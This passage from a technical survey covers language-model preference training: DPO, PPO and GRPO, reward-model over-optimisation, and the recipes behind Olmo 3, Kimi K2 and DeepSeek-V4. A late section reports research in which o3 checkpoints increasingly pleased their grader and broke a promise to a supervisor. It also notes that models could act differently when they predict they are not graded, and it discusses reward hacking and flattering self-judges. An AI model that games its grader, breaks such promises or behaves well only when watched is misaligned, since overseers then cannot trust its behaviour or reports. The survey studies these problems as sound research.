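Jian and colleagues use bilevel training, which continues supervised fine-tuning on good answers during DPO rather than stopping it beforehand. They also penalise pairs whose rejected answer has the larger gradient norm, since the preferred answer's probability can fall only in that case. On GSM8K, ordinary DPO lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 44.3 per cent after fine-tuning to 35.4 per cent, while bilevel training raised it to 49.3 per cent. Much of that gain could come from the continued fine-tuning on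 correct solutions.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises leaving the reference model only for stored answers. The penalty is based on the KL divergence. If an answer is t times as probable as under the reference model, its contribution to the divergence is proportional to t log t, which is lowest when t is 0.37. If an answer that isn't stored has at least as high a reward as the stored ones, the best policy for this objective cuts each stored answer to 37 per cent of its original probability or less.

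The SquaredPO method replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when t is 1. Earlier work had allowed only convex functions, but this one is nonconvex. Preferred answers still lost probability, but much less than under DPO, and only 4.21 per cent of those that fell in the first pass kept falling. The policy may also have changed very little. After one pass, GPT-4 preferred SquaredPO's summaries to the starting model's 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.8 for DPO, though DPO did much worse with longer training. SquaredPO's implicit reward for an answer is β(log t)/t, which can never exceed 0.37β, so raising a preferred answer's probability can add little to its reward.

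Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the difficult pairs but don't apply the DPO loss to them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then moves the weights towards the changes that did both. Unlike DPO, this requires the preferred answer's own probability to rise.

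| Repair | Test | DPO | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| Bilevel training | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 49.6% | 54.4% |
| SquaredPO | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| ComPO | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| ComPO | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 35.8% |
| ComPO | Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.4% | 10.5% |

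The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length. Chen and colleagues suggest that ComPO did worse on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, because its answers were shorter and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

They also tried removing pairs whose answers had similar log-probabilities, a much cruder filter than the CHES score, but this made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) likewise argues against discarding difficult pairs. It uses them for supervised fine-tuning and reports better results than adding a likelihood term to DPO.

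### When the fall does damage

A preferred answer is only the better of two, so the best policy may well lower its probability. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and people usually prefer B to A. But with β at 0.5, the ideal policy lowers B's probability from 0.40 to 0.33 because C is better than both. The two-stage method would do the same. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction-following that displacement there is often benign.

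A drop in the preferred answer's probability is more likely to be harmless when many different answers would be acceptable, as with an open-ended request for advice, because another good answer can easily gain the lost probability. The drop is riskier when most of the alternatives are wrong, as in mathematics, or when the main alternative to a refusal is a harmful answer. The risk grows further when both answers in a pair are of the same kind, because the labels then don't show which kind is better.

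Methods that keep sampling from the current policy have some protection, because if "Yes" starts to replace "No", it will appear among the new answers and a reward model or other judge can give it a low score. In the refusal experiment, the models generated their answers only once, before training, so the labels did not cover the compliant answers that emerged later. Developers who use DPO on fixed data can still generate answers during training and read them. The log-probabilities of the stored answers are not enough, because they fall in the same way whether the model shifts from "Yes" to "yes" or from "No" to "Yes".

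## Over-optimisation and unstable training on both routes

A training run is unstable if it collapses partway through, or if a small change in the settings or the random seed leads to a much worse policy. Developers usually notice instability because the reward drops or the answers turn into gibberish. Over-optimisation is harder to spot because the training score rises smoothly and every run may produce a similar policy. The answers still get worse, because the score only approximates what people want. When people call DPO more stable than PPO, they usually mean that DPO training collapses less often.

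### Why PPO is hard to run

PPO learns from a sample of the policy's answers, which makes its updates noisy. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 11 and 9. The simplest method, REINFORCE without a baseline, samples an answer and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. Both rewards are positive, so sampling the worse answer also makes it more likely. If one parameter sets the log-odds of the better answer, the update is 5.5 after the better answer and −4.5 after the worse one. The average update is 0.5, which favours the better answer, but each update differs from that average by 5.

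Subtracting the average reward of 10 removes this noise. The rewards become 1 and −1, and the update is 0.5 whichever answer the policy gives. PPO's value model supplies such a baseline, but it has to learn what the average reward is. If it predicts 6 instead of 10, the updates are 2.5 and −1.5, which still average 0.5 but are noisy again.

The value model also has to learn while the policy changes. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a central cause of instability in reinforcement learning generally. Supervised learning uses a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning each policy update changes the data for the next one. Value models also often learn partly from their own predictions, so their errors can build up.

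The scale of the reward matters because the best policy depends on the reward divided by β. If a new reward model gives scores twice as large, the KL penalty is effectively half as strong. Developers must also choose learning rates for two networks, the batch size, the number of updates per batch and the limit on each step. Such settings determined whether PPO beat DPO in the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues.

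### Removing the value model

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no value model. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. Subtracting this baseline from the answer's reward gives its advantage. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the others has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33.

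GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. These are the RLOO figures multiplied by three quarters, so up to this point the two algorithms differ only by a constant factor. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

That division makes the scale of the reward irrelevant to these figures, so developers have less to tune. But scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 also become 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the rest. A gap of 0.01 may be only reward model error, yet it affects training as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

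Removing the value model seems to do little harm, since REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO when Spangher and colleagues gave both the same tuning budget. But the policy still generates its own training data, and developers still have to choose a learning rate and a KL penalty. One of the GRPO variants Li tested failed almost completely.

Separate GRPO runs can also produce very different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order. Half the runs used one wording of the reward request and half used another, and within each half only the seed changed. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the model chose its own rewards from 0 to 9 with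 no criteria, so the runs had no common target.

### DPO's sensitivity to its settings

DPO trains on a fixed dataset without a value model, which removes most of these sources of noise. It can still fail, as in the programming run by Xu and colleagues where the model solved no problems. The main settings are β, the learning rate and the length of training, and their effects are hard to separate.

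On a pair with a single label, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers, but more and more slowly. The pair's weight in the gradient falls to a tenth of its starting value when the implicit reward gap reaches about 2.9. To reach that point, the log-probability gap has to widen by 29 when β is 0.1 and by 294 when β is 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy keep moving for much longer, and the learning rate and number of updates then largely determine where it ends up.

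No study seems to have run PPO and DPO with many seeds under matched conditions and compared how much the results varied. The claim that DPO is more stable rests more on its simpler procedure and developers' experience than on measured variation between runs.

### Measuring over-optimisation of a reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer in each as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

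They used each proxy to improve the answers of a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, through either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two short formulas fit the gold scores well. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

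best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it needs no measurement. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, which are made-up values, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
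| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Picking the answer the proxy rates highest from 22,000 is no better than picking it from six, because the larger group contains more answers that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. This test is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

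Larger reward models had a smaller b. In the example, halving b would move the peak from a KL divergence of 4 to 16 and double its height. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, so a larger reward model helped mainly by delaying the decline.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Making four passes through the same data instead of one did not improve the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

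The KL penalty result is less favourable to the two-stage method. In these PPO runs, the penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with Song and colleagues' coverage argument, which only requires the penalty to limit the policy's movement.

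### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 point above average, and an answer that scores 4 points above has an expected true score 2 points above. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore keeps raising the true score on average, though only half as much as the proxy score.

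Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, even after the extra text stops helping.

Their design leaves out another source of error: people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to favour such answers too. Using a gold model can't expose this error, because its scores define what is right.

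### The same rise and fall under DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO is prone to over-optimisation even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is another direct method, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap in their implicit rewards reaches 1. The researchers tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

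With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. With small values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The trends were similar with a Gemma model and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO or SLiC. DPO's loss favours an ever wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, but this can't be the whole explanation, because SLiC, like IPO, has a finite target gap.

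The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and started to decline almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policy size made almost no difference to over-optimisation, but reward model size made a large difference. These findings are consistent because the policy is also the reward model under a direct method.

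The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula's good fit is weak evidence about the cause of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues think the cause may well differ between the two routes. PPO uses a reward model to score new answers during training, and the model scores some of them wrongly. DPO never scores new answers during training, but its loss leaves the probabilities of unseen answers largely undetermined, as in the counterexamples by Song and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

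Length was again part of the problem. Smaller models' implicit rewards followed answer length more closely than those of larger models. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline.

These experiments can't show which route over-optimises more, because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of quality. One study scored outputs with a gold reward model and the other with GPT-4.

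### Noticing the decline

Developers can't detect over-optimisation from the PPO training score alone, because in the gold-model experiments that score kept rising after true quality had peaked. But they can compare it with ratings from people or from another reward model. If the training score rises while those ratings fall, the policy has probably started to exploit errors in the reward model it was trained on.

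Rafailov and colleagues found that the obvious quantities to watch with DPO, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, were not useful guides to the win rate. Under IPO, models that ranked more pairs correctly seemed to write better summaries, but only because larger models were better at both. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

The log-probability of the preferred answers is a little more useful. If the reference model was fine-tuned on those answers, the average fall in their log-probability approximates a KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, which measures how far the policy has moved. Developers can compute this fall from the stored answers alone. In these experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the distance grew, but the best distance varies with the model and the method.

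To make up for the missing warning signal, developers can generate answers from saved copies of the policy and have a person or a reward model judge them. The best copy may come a quarter of the way through the data, so testing only the finished policy can miss it. These checks give up some of DPO's simplicity. If a reward model does the judging, the developer still has an explicit reward, but uses it for measurement instead of training.

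### Defences that use a reward model

Developers who use a separate reward model can train several and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. Suppose three reward models score a familiar answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one at 0.5, 1.2 and 4.0. Training on the third model's scores alone would favour the strange answer. Training on the lowest of the three scores would favour the familiar answer, by 1.9 to 0.5.

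Rafailov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of such ensembles. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. A partial benefit makes sense because reward models trained on the same comparisons can share the same errors. If all three models overrate long answers, for example, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

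Another defence is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one long run to d = 4 reaches a gold score of 1.23. Four runs of length 1, each with a freshly trained reward model, would gain 1 each, for a total of 4. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate, and they expect the formula to fail for very short runs.

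Some experimental evidence supports the idea behind retraining the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues found that reward models worked poorly for training if they were accurate on stored answers but not on the policy's own answers, and retraining is meant to correct that mismatch. However, the new information comes from the new human labels, and online DPO could train on those labels directly.

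Developers can also stop training before the peak. In the gold-model experiments, policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a KL limit measured on a small policy might also work for a larger one trained against the same reward model. Developers can stop training early with direct methods too, but the best stopping point for those methods changed with the size of the policy.

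### Models that try to please their grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. Some recent models do reason about how training will score them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to do what it believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning any automated process that scores its outputs.

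A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers gave models false beliefs that made these aims conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes loops the way its supposed grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

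On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been deliberately trained to please. Training a model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader, as measured by the method, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, although the size of the trend varied. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training.

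Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in rates between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. This is more informative than the separate rates, because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its previous level. The researchers suspect that any document about promises and honesty makes a model more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar effect in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only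 by falsifying reports.

Gao and colleagues measured how policies exploit errors in a reward model, a problem that a more accurate reward model helped to reduce. Greater accuracy may not be enough for a model that seeks its grader's approval, because it may behave perfectly when an accurate grader evaluates it and still behave badly when it predicts that it won't be graded.

*Physics of RL* suggests why reinforcement learning might favour such a model. In its toy model, a habit that works in one kind of task is of little use in others, while working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them, so more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several reinforcement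 learning setups. The measurements are meant to give researchers a common basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures.

### Whether direct methods have the same effect

No one appears to have run a comparable test on DPO. The effect may be weaker, because a policy trained on fixed pairs is never scored on its own answers during training. But people or models chose the preferred answers, so a policy could in principle learn to produce whatever those judges like.

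The closest evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. According to the model card for *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, training starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), whose rewards can be checked automatically. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked how often the model remarks that it is being tested. DPO sharply reduced these remarks, and RLVR brought them back on every benchmark.

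This fits the idea that direct training is less likely to make a model attend to its graders, but a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader. The model might also notice tests as often as before but mention them less. Bharadwaj and Kirk attribute the remarks about tests mostly to the training data, so different preference pairs could have had a different effect.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce grader-pleasing either. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This test measures what RLVR added, so it doesn't show what DPO had done earlier. Researchers would need to give the same false beliefs to checkpoints from before and after DPO, and to a model trained by reinforcement learning on the comparisons used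 for DPO.

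## What published training recipes do with reward models

Published recipes for large models combine many choices at once, so they can't isolate the effect of a reward model as experiments on small models can. But they show which methods developers rely on when a training run is expensive.

The most detailed recent recipes come from developers that release their models' weights. They include *Olmo 3* (2025) from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from DeepSeek. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 and Ai2's for Tülu 3 illustrate practice in 2024.

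Several of these recipes use a language model as a judge, which developers often call a generative reward model. The judge writes an assessment of the answer, whereas an ordinary reward model only outputs a number.

| Recipe | DPO | Separate learned reward model | Checking program | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | After fine-tuning, in each round | Chooses answers for fine-tuning | Filters code data | Filters data |
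| Tülu 3 (2024) | After fine-tuning | Gives PPO's value model its starting weights | Reward in reinforcement learning | Builds DPO pairs |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | None reported | Scores factual support in reinforcement learning | Reward in reinforcement learning | Filters data; reward in reinforcement learning |
| *Olmo 3* | After fine-tuning | None reported | Filters data; reward in reinforcement learning | Builds DPO pairs; reward in reinforcement learning |
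| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | None reported | None reported | Reward in reinforcement learning | Reward in reinforcement learning |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | None reported | Dropped | Reward in reinforcement learning | Reward in reinforcement learning |

All four recent recipes use reinforcement learning, and none uses PPO. They use GRPO or similar algorithms that need no value model.

### Why a developer's choice is weak evidence

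A particular step in a strong model's recipe may not have improved the model, and developers don't choose steps on results alone. Meta's team preferred DPO to PPO for Llama 3 partly because it needed less computation. The Olmo team trained with DPO for a single pass through the data because earlier projects had done so. They also reused the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning data for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the time and computing power to test a separate mixture.

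Generating fresh answers during training takes a large share of the compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, 20 servers generated answers while 8 updated the policy. In one typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and the update took only 125 of those.

Even an unusually open recipe can be hard to repeat. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and found that Ai2 had not published the logged settings of its reinforcement learning runs. The run names gave learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but the published commands set 5 × 10⁻⁷. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models follow the same pattern.

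### Rewards that select the data

A developer can train the policy with DPO and still depend on an explicit reward model to select the data. For Llama 3, a reward model scored typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became an example for fine-tuning. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of only about 2.4 for choosing from 30 answers, which limits how far the reward model's errors can distort the result.

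Explicit rewards also build the pairs for DPO. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, several models answered each prompt and a GPT model judged the answers. The team first tried to improve on the OLMo 2 pairs with a stronger judge and newer models to write the answers. This brought no gain, so they changed which answers went into each pair:

| Source of the DPO pairs | Average benchmark score |
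|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model before DPO) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Stronger judge and newer answer-writing models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| No judge, preferring a large model's answer to a small model's | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-against-small pairs together | 60.4 |

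The team suspects that the newer models' answers were so uniformly good that the pairs had too little contrast. This fits the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training on pairs where both answers were refusals made a model refuse less often. A better judge can't help much when the answers in a pair barely differ. Pairs built without a judge did about as well as the best judged pairs, but combining the two added almost 3 points, so the judge seems to have contributed something that model size did not.

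In both kinds of pair, the preferred answer tended to be longer than the rejected one. The difference was at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs. For pairs built without a judge, the figure was 564, because larger models tend to write more. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but reinforcement learning then progressed more reliably and produced a better model than it did without the limit.

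A simpler use of a reward model is to filter training data. Moonshot's developers simulated agents that used software tools, had a judge compare each attempt with written criteria, and kept only the successful attempts for fine-tuning Kimi K2.

Rewards can also balance several aims. Moonshot's Toggle method alternates between rewarding correct answers of any length and rewarding only those within a token limit. The limit applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens and the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate. During the limited phase, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens gets no reward if three of four attempts were right, but full reward if only one was. In tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle shortened answers by 25 to 30 per cent with little loss of performance.

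Finally, developers use judges to compare finished models, as in AlpacaEval. The Olmo team also ran what they call a "vibe test", in which they read a model's answers to a set of test questions. Automatic scores were apparently not enough for them to choose between policies, because they started reinforcement learning from two DPO-trained versions of Olmo 3 Instruct, one with the best benchmark scores and one with slightly lower scores but better answers in the vibe test.

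### One request through Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, is trained in three stages. All three include requests like "plan a week of cheap dinners," taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the first stage, the model DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning and a dinner plan. Filters remove incomplete or repetitive text, and the base model learns to imitate the rest. The 32-billion-parameter model trained twice on about 2.25 million examples, covering mathematics, code, chat and other subjects.

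In the second stage, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B each write an answer to the same prompt. The larger model's answer is treated as preferred without anyone comparing the two, and DPO trains on such pairs for 200,000 prompts. The rejected answers were needed for the improvement. Fine-tuning a development model on the preferred answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

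In the third stage, the policy writes several plans, Qwen3-32B scores each from 0 to 1, and training favours the plans that score above the group's average. For other prompts, programs check mathematics and code, or check whether an answer meets every stated constraint, such as a word limit.

The team uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and has no KL penalty. They report that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Without the penalty, this stage no longer has the objective that the two-stage method shares with DPO in the equivalence proof.

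People's preferences affect the second and third stages only indirectly. Qwen3-32B generates the preferred answers for DPO and later judges the chat answers, so any bias it has could affect the policy twice.

The first reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter model lasted 750 steps. The team later extended it to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
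|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-corrected) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the gain in programming, while reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score on following precise instructions, which its reward programs could check. DPO also raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning erased that gain, even though about a fifth of its prompts were chat prompts scored by a judge. Training on an explicit reward improved what the reward measured well, which did not include chat quality as measured by AlpacaEval.

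The team also tried each stage separately on the 7-billion-parameter model. The average score was 70.1 after fine-tuning, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, 72.7 with DPO added, and 74.1 with both. The separate gains of 1.8 and 2.6 points nearly add up to the combined gain of 4.0, so the model seems to have learned largely different things from DPO and reinforcement learning. These are single runs on different data, so they can't show which method is better. DPO may be good preparation partly because the DPO-trained model was more likely to solve a hard mathematics problem at least once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

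### Explicit rewards without a fitted reward model

In the original debate, using an explicit reward meant fitting a model to human comparisons. These are now two separate questions, because programs that check a model's answers supply an explicit reward without any comparisons.

Written rubrics extend the idea to answers that no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model turns a question and a good reference answer into a weighted list of criteria. They can be essential, important or optional, or can name a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decides which criteria an answer meets. For the user who is panicking about a presentation, a rubric might look like this:

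| Criterion | Weight | Blunt reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: gives a workable plan for tonight | 5 | Met | Met |
| Important: acknowledges the user's worry | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Optional: is under 30 words | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Pitfall: does not suggest rehearsing all night | 2 | Met | Met |
| Share of total weight | | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The warm reply scores higher, which matches the choice a person made when comparing the two. If the weights for sympathy and brevity were swapped, the two scores would be too. A rubric is easy to read and edit, but someone has to decide what matters to users. With a fitted reward model, the comparisons would determine that.

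Human comparisons also remain in these recipes. Kimi K2 judges its own answers in pairs, using rubrics for general values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained it as a judge on a mixture of preference datasets.

DeepSeek's developers abandoned reward models that output a single number. In DeepSeek-V4, one network both answers prompts and judges the answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. The developers say this requires only a small set of human annotations. DPO also uses the policy as its own reward model, but it computes the reward from token probabilities, while DeepSeek-V4 judges the complete answer by generating reasoning about it. The difference probably matters, since Razin and colleagues got a more accurate reward by asking a model whether an answer was correct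 than by using an implicit reward.

### Implicit rewards inside reinforcement learning

Two of these recipes also contain the mathematics of DPO, although neither uses DPO itself. For each answer, Kimi K2's reinforcement learning minimises this loss:

loss = (r(y) − average reward of the group − τ × log(π(y)/old(y)))²

Here "old" is the policy that generated the answers, and τ corresponds to β. The last term is an implicit reward, so training makes it match the explicit reward, and the group's average reward replaces the unknown constant β log Z. If one answer in four is right, its reward is 0.75 above the average. With τ at 0.5, the target for its log ratio is 1.5, which would make it about 4.5 times as probable. Reward distillation works in much the same way but uses stored answers instead of the fresh ones Kimi K2 uses.

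DeepSeek's developers trained more than ten specialist models with GRPO, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then combined them. The final model generates its own answers and learns to minimise its KL divergence from the relevant specialists. For a single specialist, this divergence can be rewritten exactly:

KL(policy ‖ specialist) = KL(policy ‖ start) − average of log(specialist(y)/start(y))

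The average is over the policy's answers, and "start" is the model before this stage. The last term is the specialist's implicit reward with β at 1. Minimising the divergence therefore maximises this reward on newly sampled answers, with the usual KL penalty. But the implicit reward comes from training the specialist on explicit rewards, so those still shape the final model.

### Where nobody can check the answer

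A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether advice is wise or an essay is interesting. Judges and rubrics cover these cases by relying on other models, which can be wrong or exploited. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own rubric before it answers. The paper warns that the model could earn a high reward by setting a few trivial criteria, such as requiring a dinner plan to mention seven days. The method therefore also scores each answer against a reference rubric that the model did not write.

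Training for Moonshot's Kimi K2 includes a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It also uses a trained judge to detect factual claims that the supplied material doesn't support, though the judge can't catch errors in the material itself. Kimi K2.5's training uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't exploit a single one.

A model that judges its own answers may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. If training makes it favour flattery, it could write more flattering answers and also score them higher, so its scores would not reveal the problem. Moonshot's developers try to prevent this by continually retraining Kimi K2's judge on tasks with checkable answers. They argue that this also grounds its more subjective judgements, but getting better at recognising correct mathematics may not make a model a better judge of poetry.

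Mixing different rewards can limit the damage from optimizing only one. An Olmo model trained only to follow precise instructions got better at following them, but its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding other tasks, including chat scored by a judge, largely prevented this trade-off in that experiment, although the AlpacaEval score still fell in the longer 32-billion-parameter run.

### Which way the field is moving

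Ji and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was moving away from reinforcement learning towards methods like DPO. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) gives a different history, in which DPO simplified the two-stage method in 2023 and large-scale reinforcement learning returned with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

The recent recipes fit Tie's account better. All four use reinforcement learning, and only Olmo 3 also uses DPO. According to the Olmo team, most recent projects to build reasoning models had skipped preference tuning. They mention SmolLM3 as an exception, and it supports Ji and colleagues, since its developers used fine-tuning and DPO without reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues were also right that developers were moving away from PPO, though these recipes mostly replaced it with simpler reinforcement learning.

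Swamy and colleagues claim that the most capable models almost always come from a two-stage procedure, in which developers fit a reward model to preference data and then use it to label new answers for reinforcement learning. Llama 3, one of the models they cite, only partly follows this procedure. Meta's team fit a reward model but used it to select examples, then trained the policy with DPO, repeating the process over several rounds with new data.

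The recent recipes keep the second stage and largely replace the first. Kimi K2 comes closest to the original description because its judge was trained on preference data, but much of its reward comes from programs. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument also applies to rewards learned from a checking program's verdicts. If their claim is extended from fitted reward models to any explicit reward, it describes all four recent recipes, including the one that uses DPO.
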